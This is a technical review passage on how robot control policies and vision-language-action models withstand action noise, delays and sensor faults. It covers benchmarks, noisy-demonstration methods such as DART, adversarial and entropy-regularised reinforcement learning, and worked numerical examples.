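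A different method from 2025, introduced in *Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, is also called RobustVLA. It continues a model's training with online reinforcement learning and adds a penalty that encourages smooth behaviour, to keep the policy stable when its actions are disturbed.

### Tests of newer robot models

Some recent benchmarks leave out action noise. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests robot foundation models with 28 disturbances, all of which affect only the images or the instructions. But *VLA-Corrector* (2026) tests π0.5, the successor to π0, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on normalised actions, both alone and together with target objects and goals moved by 10 cm.

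*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests delayed actions alongside camera faults, at three levels of severity. These are π0.5's success rates in percent:

| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed actions | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
| Camera shake | 72.0 | 63.0 | 23.5 |
| Shifted camera | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Blurred images | 72.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Noisy images | 74.0 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

Severe blur made π0.5 fail completely, while severe image noise had almost no effect. Delayed actions had an effect between these two. A general claim that a model is robust or fragile to "observation" disturbances would therefore hide the large difference between blur and image noise.

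In pilot tests for *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), delay was the most destructive fault. When commands took effect 400 milliseconds late, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97% to 1%. The model executes actions in blocks of eight, at 50 milliseconds per action, so the delay lasted exactly one block. When the model planned its second block, the arm hadn't started the first, and the camera still showed the arm in its original position. The model was therefore likely to command the same movement again.

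Almost all of this loss was avoidable in principle, because a replay of recorded actions that compensated for the delay succeeded in every delay condition. The replay has to know the delay in advance, but engineers can measure a fixed delay. The benchmark's designers left delay out of the main test and plan to release the data separately. A fixed delay isn't random noise, so this result doesn't show how the model would respond to jitter in its motors.

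Newer models also differ in which disturbances make them fail. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies twenty disturbances while the robot is working. Under one, the model X-VLA succeeded 3.3% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 86.7%. Under another, X-VLA succeeded 96.7% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 18.3%.

### Are actions the most fragile part of the loop?

Guo and colleagues call action the most fragile of the four types of input and output they tested. But an earlier study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), found that controllers trained with reinforcement learning coped better with disturbances to their actions than with disturbances to their observations or to the robot itself.

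The main task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four algorithms, PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP, were trained without disturbances. RARL and RAP train against an adversary or a group of adversaries to make the policy more robust. The tests applied an extra force to the cart (an action disturbance), a force to the top of the pole, or an error to the sensor readings. Each disturbance could be random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or a repeating wave.

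The results depended on the shape of the disturbance. PPO performed almost perfectly with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart. White noise in the actions or the sensor readings did little harm. A two-step impulse on the cart could make the pole fall, while a two-step error in the readings hardly mattered even when it was very large. Repeating waves did more harm in the readings than in the force on the cart, and soon reduced the score to almost zero. A brief sensor error disappears when the sensor recovers, but a push leaves the cart and pole in a different position. A repeating sensor error keeps producing wrong commands.

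Some failures also barely lower the score. Glossop and colleagues average the reward over the length of each episode, including episodes that end early, so a policy that balances the pole well for 50 steps and then suddenly drops it can score almost as high as one that balances it for the full 250.

**Scaling.** The contradiction mostly comes from comparing quantities that have no common scale. In the cart-pole test, action disturbances are in newtons, while sensor errors are in metres, radians and their rates of change. To see why this matters, take the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + u + w, and suppose that the policy u = −0.70x reads its position with an error v. The next state is then

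x′ = 0.40x − 0.70v + w.

If sensor readings and actions are both in centimetres, a sensor error of 1 does 70% as much damage as an action error of 1. If the sensor reports millimetres instead and the policy converts them correctly, a sensor error of 1 does only 7% as much damage. This change of units alone makes the policy seem ten times as robust to sensor noise.

The forces on the cart and the pole share a unit, so comparing them is more meaningful. However, the pole has only a tenth of the cart's mass, and a force at its tip tilts it directly. The greater performance loss from forces on the pole may therefore be due more to mechanics than to what the controller learned.

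Guo and colleagues try to make disturbances comparable by expressing each as a percentage of its largest allowed value, but equal percentages aren't equally strong disturbances. An image contains thousands of pixels, and a network can average over many of them. If independent noise changes each pixel by 5%, the average over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes by only about 0.5%. A robot arm's command usually has about seven numbers, each of which affects the movement directly, so the noise within a single command doesn't average out.

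The individual results also don't support a simple ranking of action and image faults. Of all 17 disturbances, π0 did worst when 10% of the image pixels were stuck at extreme values, succeeding 20.8% of the time. OpenVLA's worst result, a 0.8% success rate, came from noisy images. Action faults were worse on average, but that average depends on which faults the researchers chose and how strong they made them.

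**Task precision.** Differences between tasks can explain why the same noise causes a small loss in one study and a large loss in another. The cart-pole score falls gradually as the pole and cart move away from the target, while an arm either completes its task or fails. Suppose noise makes the machine's position error normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3. If the score at each step is exp(−x²), a simplified version of the cart-pole score, the average is 92% of the maximum. If the machine must be within 0.5 of the target at ten separate moments, it succeeds 37% of the time.

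The effect of action noise on the total-correlation method (MTC) depended heavily on the task in robot manipulation tests. The noise had σ = 2.0, and the program then limited each action to between −1 and 1, so even a command of zero became a full-strength movement 62% of the time. MTC still pulled a handle successfully 98% of the time, the same rate as in a separate test with a heavier robot and no action noise, so this task evidently tolerates very inaccurate movements. In a sweeping task, MTC succeeded 29% of the time with the heavier robot but only 1% of the time with the noise.

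**Type of training.** Guo and colleagues attribute the performance loss to compounding error, which online reinforcement learning can reduce because the policy practises correcting its own errors. π0's improvement with more demonstrations fits this explanation. However, Guo and colleagues' comparison with reinforcement learning is weak, because the noise levels of 0.1 or more that they cite from Tessler and colleagues measure an adversary's share of control, not the size of an error added to the action.

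The results from walking robots suggest that the type of training alone doesn't explain the difference. Under random motor scaling, offline policies lost only 3 to 12 percentage points more than online policies, and offline policies with a slower gait lost less than the online ones. Training designed for robustness also made little difference in the cart-pole tests. RAP did best under random action noise, but PPO did best under lasting and repeating action disturbances. Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with action noise, but found no clear improvement.

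A fairer test would train one policy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same arm and tasks, then run both at the same noise levels. The action noise should match what the real motors produce, and the sensor noise should match what the real cameras produce. An engineer could then tell whether action noise or sensor noise lowers performance more on that robot, though the answer might differ for another robot.

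## Does training with noise make a policy robust to noise?

Training with noise can make a policy robust to noise. Go-Explore's networks scored far higher under sticky actions after they had trained with sticky actions. But "training with noise" can mean three different procedures, and a policy can learn different things from each.

| Procedure | What happens during training | What the policy can learn |
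|---|---|---|
| Noisy demonstrations | The machine executes the expert's action plus noise, and the log keeps the action the expert intended | How the expert corrects deviations |
| Noisy reinforcement learning | The learner acts and collects rewards in a noisy world | How to correct deviations, and which risks are worth taking |
| Worst-case training | An adversary chooses the disturbance that lowers the reward most | How to limit the damage from that kind of disturbance |

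In all three procedures, the machine executes the disturbed action and the learner observes the result, unlike the methods in the previous section that altered recorded actions without executing them. Many tests of the three procedures run the trained policy without noise, which measures how well it learned but not how well it withstands noise.

### DART

An expert who rarely makes mistakes gives few examples of recovery. DAgger gets them by asking the expert to label the states that the learned policy reaches. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of this approach: people find the labelling tedious, a half-trained robot can reach dangerous states, and frequent retraining takes a lot of computation. DART instead leaves the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's commands, so the expert has to correct the resulting errors.

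The noise should resemble the errors that the learned policy will make, because the demonstrations then pass through the states that those errors lead to. Nobody knows these errors before training, so DART works in rounds:

1. The expert gives demonstrations while the machine adds Gaussian noise to every command.
2. A network learns to predict the intended commands from all the demonstrations so far.
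3. On demonstrations held out from training, the program measures the difference e between the network's command and the expert's. The average of eeᵀ is a matrix Σ̂ that records how much each motor's command is off and which motors err together.
4. The next round uses noise with the covariance matrix

Σ = E · Σ̂ / (H · tr Σ̂),

where H is the number of steps and tr Σ̂ is the average squared error per step. This keeps the pattern of the errors but sets the expected total of the squared noise over an episode to E. The engineer can choose an E larger than the measured error, since the policy will probably make larger errors once it drifts away from the demonstrations.

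Laskey and colleagues support the method with a bound on the difference between the policy's total loss on its own states and its loss on the demonstrations. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most H√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's episodes differ from the noisy expert's. D is infinite if a deterministic expert and its imitator ever disagree, and Laskey and colleagues argue that adding noise to the expert makes it finite. With continuous actions, the added noise makes D finite only if the imitator's actions are noisy too.

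The bound is also very loose, so the evidence for DART comes from its experiments. If the expert and the imitator both act with noise that matches the imitator's errors, D grows by half the number of motors at each step. For a humanoid with 17 motors, run for 500 steps, D is 4,250 and the bound is about 23,000, but the loss can't exceed 500.

The simulated tests used four walking robots, with a trained network as the expert. To make imitation harder, the learner received only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while plain behaviour cloning did worse on two, the Walker and the Humanoid. On the Humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger collected data with policies whose reward was over 80% lower than the expert's. DART also took about a third of DAgger's computing time.

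In the physical test, a Toyota robot had to push groceries aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each condition:

| Noise in the last 30 demonstrations | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Three times the measured squared error | 79% |
| Six times the measured squared error | 72% |

Laskey and colleagues suggest that the strongest noise may have been too much for the human experts. But with 20 tests per policy and four policies per condition, the difference between 79% and 72% could be due to chance. The gain over plain cloning is much larger. Because the robot had no added noise in the test, this gain shows that noisy demonstrations reduced the damage from the policy's own errors.

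### The noise-injection theorem

Zhang and colleagues simplify the procedure. Their noise has a fixed size and no preferred direction, and the engineer collects all the data in one round. Half of the demonstrations have no noise. In the other half, the machine executes the expert's action plus σz, where z is a random point in a ball of radius 1. (Here σ is the largest possible size of the noise, not its standard deviation.)

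They prove that the imitator's trajectory error, the capped sum of squared differences used earlier for action chunking, is at most

constant · (H/σ²) · error on the demonstrations.

This rules out exponential growth with the horizon H, even if the system is unstable without control. The result requires that the expert's loop be incrementally stable, that the dynamics and both policies be smooth, and that the noise not exceed a limit that depends on how sharply the dynamics and policies curve. The dynamics are deterministic apart from the injected noise, and the imitator runs without noise.

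Noise in every possible direction of the state isn't necessary. Near the expert's path, a deviation d changes approximately as

dₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)dₜ + Beₜ.

A describes how a deviation carries over to the next step, B how commands affect the state, and K how the expert responds to deviations. The term e can be either injected noise or the imitator's error. Both act through the same motors, so noise spreads the demonstrations most in the directions where the imitator's errors would build up most. The imitator's errors can't push the system in any direction that noise can't, apart from effects of order d² due to curvature. For small deviations, those effects are harmless because the policies are smooth.

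For example, suppose the expert's loop multiplies deviations by 0.9 per step in a slow direction and by 0.1 in a fast one. Independent noise with standard deviation s spreads the states by 2.3s in the slow direction and 1.0s in the fast one. If the imitator's typical error on these demonstrations is 0.1s, its gain can be off by at most about 0.04 in the slow direction and 0.1 in the fast one. The imitator's loop then multiplies deviations by at most 0.94 and 0.2, so it is stable in both directions. The slow direction has less room for error, but the noise also provides more information about it.

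This also explains the factor 1/σ² in the theorem. For a given error on the demonstrations, doubling the noise halves the possible error in the gain, and so quarters the squared error. Traditional system identification methods require the state to vary in all directions, which is hard to arrange for a humanoid with 376 state variables and 17 motors.

### Clean labels and clean demonstrations

The log should record the intended action as the training label, not the noisy action the machine executed. If the noise has mean 0, a learner with unlimited data could average it out, but reducing label noise of 0.4 to an average error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 examples in similar states. In HalfCheetah tests by Zhang and colleagues, learning from noisy labels was catastrophic, while the same amount of noise with clean labels improved the policy.

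Some demonstrations should also be free of noise. Zhang and colleagues show why with a high-dimensional system, x′ = x + u, in which the expert cancels the deviation with u = −x. Without noise, the system reaches 0 after one step and stays there. With noise, every later state is σz, where z is a random point in a ball and σ sets the noise scale. These states are rarely near 0, because the chance that a random point lies within half the ball's radius of the centre is 1 in 64 in 6 dimensions and 1 in 131,072 in 17. Noisy demonstrations therefore contain few examples of the states where the noise-free system stays.

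The noisy demonstrations may therefore never show what the expert does near 0, where the imitator will operate. A smooth imitator can match all of them and still have an error of order σ² at 0. One noise-free demonstration would reveal this error. Including noise-free demonstrations lets the engineer use much stronger noise, which helps the learner estimate the gain. Otherwise, the engineer would have to keep σ small to limit the error.

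### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with episodes of 300 steps. For each setting, they trained five policies and ran 100 test episodes. On HalfCheetah, they varied the noise level σ from 0 to 1 and kept half of the demonstrations noise-free. Noise at σ = 1 typically disturbs each motor command by about 0.4, on a range from −1 to 1. With strong enough noise, the method outperformed plain cloning and matched DAgger and DART, even though it never ran the learned policy to collect data. At σ = 0.5, the share of noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

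A demonstration ends if the Humanoid falls, so the researchers limited the noise to a maximum σ of 0.25 to keep demonstrations at about 80% of their possible length. Their method improved reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse.

This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that noise without a preferred direction performed badly. But their noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every motor, while the standard Humanoid accepts commands only from −0.4 to 0.4. Its typical total size was about 4.1, or 16 times the largest noise that Zhang and colleagues used on the Humanoid. The DART experiments show that such strong noise fails, but they don't show that noise must follow the pattern of the policy's errors. Zhang and colleagues tried several noise levels for their own method, so their comparison may favour it.

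Adding weak noise to half of the demonstrations helped on Tool Hang, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the noise makes long action chunks harder to learn. The expert's later actions in a chunk respond to noise that occurs after the chunk begins, so the policy can't predict them from the observation at the start of the chunk.

These experiments tested the learned policies without added noise. The corrections in the data should still help with motor noise, because a deviation needs the same correction whatever caused it. DREAM-Chunk's extra candidate blocks helped most when the experts had trained under strong noise, which supports this.

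### How much noise can the expert tolerate?

Noisy demonstrations are useful only if the expert can still do the task. To test whether it can, Maran and colleagues trained experts with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and PPO) on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. They then added Gaussian noise to the experts' actions, with a standard deviation of up to nearly half the width of the command range. Performance didn't drop significantly in at least seven of the nine combinations of algorithm and task.

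Independent errors with mean 0 add up over an episode in a system that never corrects them, so the suggestion that such noise doesn't accumulate isn't true in general. The experts probably did well because they corrected the deviations, or because the tasks tolerated them.

The result matters for the guarantee that Maran and colleagues prove, which compares an imitator with an equally noisy expert. If the noise hardly affects the expert, matching the noisy expert is nearly as good as matching the noise-free one. But the experiment measures only the experts, so it doesn't show how an imitator would perform.

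### Noise during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, as in imitation learning, training with noise lets the learner experience what happens after a deviation. The noise also affects which plan has the highest expected reward.

These two effects call for different amounts of noise. In the linear system x′ = 1.1x + u + w, the best gain is the same at every noise level, so even weak noise is enough to reveal it. In the cliff example, the best route depends on the slip rate. A robot that trains at a slip rate of 0.1% should learn to walk beside the cliff, and one that trains at 1% should learn to take the detour, so each has the wrong plan at the other's slip rate.

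If the learner finds the best policy, training at the same noise level as the test should give the best result. Learners often don't find it, which may be why DDPG gained nothing from training this way in the earlier pendulum and cart-pole tests.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained one group of agents in the original game and another in a noisy version, then tested both in the noisy version. In some cases, the agents trained without noise did better. The researchers compare this to practising tennis indoors before playing outside in the wind.

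They built small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout in which a computer could list every state. Varying the layouts, the opponents' behaviour and the noise gave 60 variants, 36 of which had injected noise. The noise changed the transition probabilities directly:

P̃(s′ | s, a) = (N · P(s′ | s, a) + δ) / (N + sum of all δ).

N is the number of states, and δ is a Gaussian random number drawn separately for each possible next state, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 0.5 in the high-noise setting. As written, the formula can give negative probabilities. If the program replaces negative values with 0, about 4% of moves at low noise and 17% at high noise lead to a random state. For example, the ghosts and food in PacMan might suddenly be rearranged, which no joystick movement could cause.

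The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, which here stored a separate value for each state and action in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played 10 test episodes after every 10 training episodes. Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents. In several variants of all three games, the agents that trained without noise scored higher in the noisy test than those that trained with it. The same happened in some variants with more natural changes, such as ghosts that could teleport.

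No policy can outscore the best policy for the noisy game when playing that game. So wherever the policies trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than those trained with it, the noise-trained policies fell short of the best possible score by at least that difference, and the learning process must have caused the shortfall.

Bono and colleagues looked for the cause in exploration by measuring the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had visited. On average, this share was higher in the variants where training in the noisy game was better. Noise-free training therefore seems to work well when it covers the situations that occur in the noisy game.

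The evidence for this explanation is modest. The rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward was 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Both correlations are positive, but the explanation predicts negative ones, because the paper subtracts the noisy group's reward from the noise-free group's. The printed definition may have the two groups reversed.

Overlapping exploration can explain why noise-free training does no harm, but not why it helps. It may help because noise makes the value estimates less precise. The agents used a learning rate of 0.05, so each update moved the estimate 5% of the way towards the latest outcome. If outcomes vary independently with a standard deviation of 200 points, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 32, however long training lasts. This fluctuation is larger than the value of a food pellet, so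 an agent could easily prefer the wrong move. Lowering the learning rate over time would reduce these errors.

It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond these games. The effect also appeared with DQN on PacMan in a supplementary test with 50 agents and 10,000 training episodes, but Bono and colleagues list deep reinforcement learning and realistic environments as open questions. The noise consisted of jumps to other states, which give an agent little practice making the gradual corrections that a robot with imprecise motors needs.

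### Scores during and after noisy training

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of artificial tasks that take little compute and let researchers vary one difficulty at a time. In the discrete noise test, the task had eight states and eight actions, and a fixed share of moves led to a random wrong state. The learners were variants of DQN and of A3C, which trains a policy on several copies of the task at once.

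Rajan and colleagues found that even 2% noise clearly lowered scores during training. When they tested the trained policies without noise, the scores depended much less on how noisy the training had been, so the training scores had understated how much the policies learned.

The size of the task helps explain the difference. Two of the eight states end the episode. Assuming a good policy would otherwise avoid them, 2% noise still ends the episode after 175 steps on average. Training scores therefore fall even if the policy is perfect. No policy can avoid this part of the drop, which disappears in a test without noise.

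This experiment can't show whether training with noise makes a policy robust to noise, because the final test had none. Its design is nearly the reverse of the Indoor-Training experiment, in which one group trained without noise and was tested with it. The two results are compatible, since a learner that trains with noise can find a good policy and still perform worse under noise than a learner that trained in easier conditions.

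Noise sometimes improved learning. A3C did better in the noise-free test after training with some transition noise, unless the rewards were also very noisy. Rajan and colleagues suggest that A3C explored too little on its own, and that random transitions took it to states it would otherwise have missed. They saw similar improvements in some Atari games. Better exploration settings might have had the same benefit without noise.

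### Training against an adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor define a decision problem for each of the two kinds of attack they study. In both, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward against the most harmful adversary.

When the adversary replaces the policy's action with probability α, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1 − α) · max Q(s, a) + α · min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the value of executing a and then continuing under the same rules. If a random action replaced the policy's choice instead, the average of Q over all actions would take the place of the minimum. The policy's choice and the adversary's contribute separately to the value, so the policy never needs to randomise.

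Using the minimum instead of the average can change the best plan. Suppose the robot beside the cliff can move in four directions, and a replaced action does harm only if it leads over the edge. An adversary would always choose that direction, so the detour becomes better once α exceeds 0.34%. Random replacement chooses it a quarter of the time, which raises the threshold to about 1.4%. At α = 1%, a robot trained against the adversary therefore takes the detour, with a penalty of 16. The cliff path would have an average penalty of about 15 under random replacement at that rate, and 12 without noise.

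When the machine instead executes the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb, the effect of the adversary's action b depends on the policy's action a, and the policy may need to randomise. For example, suppose a robot must steer left or right of a pole, actions range from −1 to 1, and an executed action of exactly 0 hits the pole. With α = 0.5, an adversary who knows a can choose b = −a and cause a collision every time. If the policy picks −1 or 1 with equal probability and the adversary can't see which before choosing b, the robot hits the pole at most half the time.

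Larger problems need an approximate method, such as robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. RARL alternates between training two networks, holding one fixed while the other trains. One network controls the robot and earns the usual reward. The other, the adversary, applies forces to the robot's body and earns the negative of that reward. The resulting policy depends on how strong the adversary is and which disturbances it can produce. RARL is not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance, because the adversary may learn poorly.

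### The price of worst-case training

Protecting a policy against an adversary can have drawbacks, as the linear system shows. Suppose the adversary chooses w at every step, and the engineer wants to minimise the largest possible ratio of total cost to the sum of w². The solution is u = −1.1x, which cancels the whole deviation. The table compares this policy with the best policy for independent noise and with a compromise.

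| Policy | Noise-free cost of recovering from x = 1 | Average cost per step, independent noise with σ = 1 | Cost per step, constant push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.70x | 1.77 | 1.77 | 4.11 |
| u = −0.9x | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.83 |
| u = −1.1x | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

Full protection cuts the control cost due to a constant push by 46% but raises both the noise-free cost and the cost due to random noise by 25%. The compromise cuts the cost due to the push by 31% and raises the other two by only 6%. Even the compromise has no benefit if the real disturbances are independent motor errors, but it makes sense for a robot that may face a steady wind or a badly calibrated motor.

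Experiments don't always show this loss of performance. Tessler and colleagues reported that their method improved performance on simulated robots even without disturbances, and Pinto and colleagues reported the same for RARL. No training method can beat the best policy for the task without disturbances, so ordinary training must have failed to find that policy in these comparisons. The adversary may have helped by taking the learner to new states, as transition noise did for A3C.

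RobustVLA's worst-case training, which only alters recorded actions, lowered π0's noise-free success rate by just half a percentage point. Training against an adversary doesn't always make a policy more robust, since plain PPO sometimes beat RARL in the earlier cart-pole tests.

### Robustness from entropy regularisation

SAC and similar algorithms maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus for varied actions, without training against an adversary. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2021 that this is equivalent to maximising expected reward under certain worst-case changes to the reward.

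A single decision is enough to show how. After the policy has fixed its action probabilities, an adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a). A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The adversary must satisfy

log Σ exp Δ(a) ≤ c, summed over all actions.

The policy's expected reward can then fall by at most c minus the policy's entropy. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one that maximises expected reward plus entropy.

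For example, suppose two routes each have a reward of 1 and c is log 2, or about 0.69. If the policy always takes the same route, the adversary can lower its reward to almost 0.31 by making the other route much better. If the policy chooses between them at random, the adversary can't lower its average reward, because it must raise one route's reward at least as much as it lowers the other's. Choosing at random therefore protects against a change that makes a favourite action worse, such as a blocked route, but it doesn't help the policy correct a motor's errors.

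Eysenbach and Levine also prove a result for disturbed transitions, but it requires the learner to maximise the logarithm of the original reward, plus a bonus for unpredictable next states and the usual entropy bonus. The result gives a lower limit on the reward under any transition probabilities close enough to those in training. In a simulator with continuous states and deterministic dynamics, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity, so the result gives no useful limit. It therefore doesn't cover the common case of a policy trained in a deterministic simulator and then run with motor noise.

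Entropy regularisation can help with motor noise more directly. During training, suppose the policy draws each command from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s. If the deployed robot commands μ(x) and its motors add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the executed actions have the same distribution as in training. SAC restricts its commands to the allowed range, so the match is only approximate near the limits. The entropy bonus discourages the learner from reducing s to zero, which may help to explain why plain SAC held up well in the earlier walking tests.

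The randomness also has a drawback. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the policy still gambled occasionally. Always taking the most probable action in deployment would prevent this, but in a task like the one with two routes, it would also remove the protection against a blocked route.
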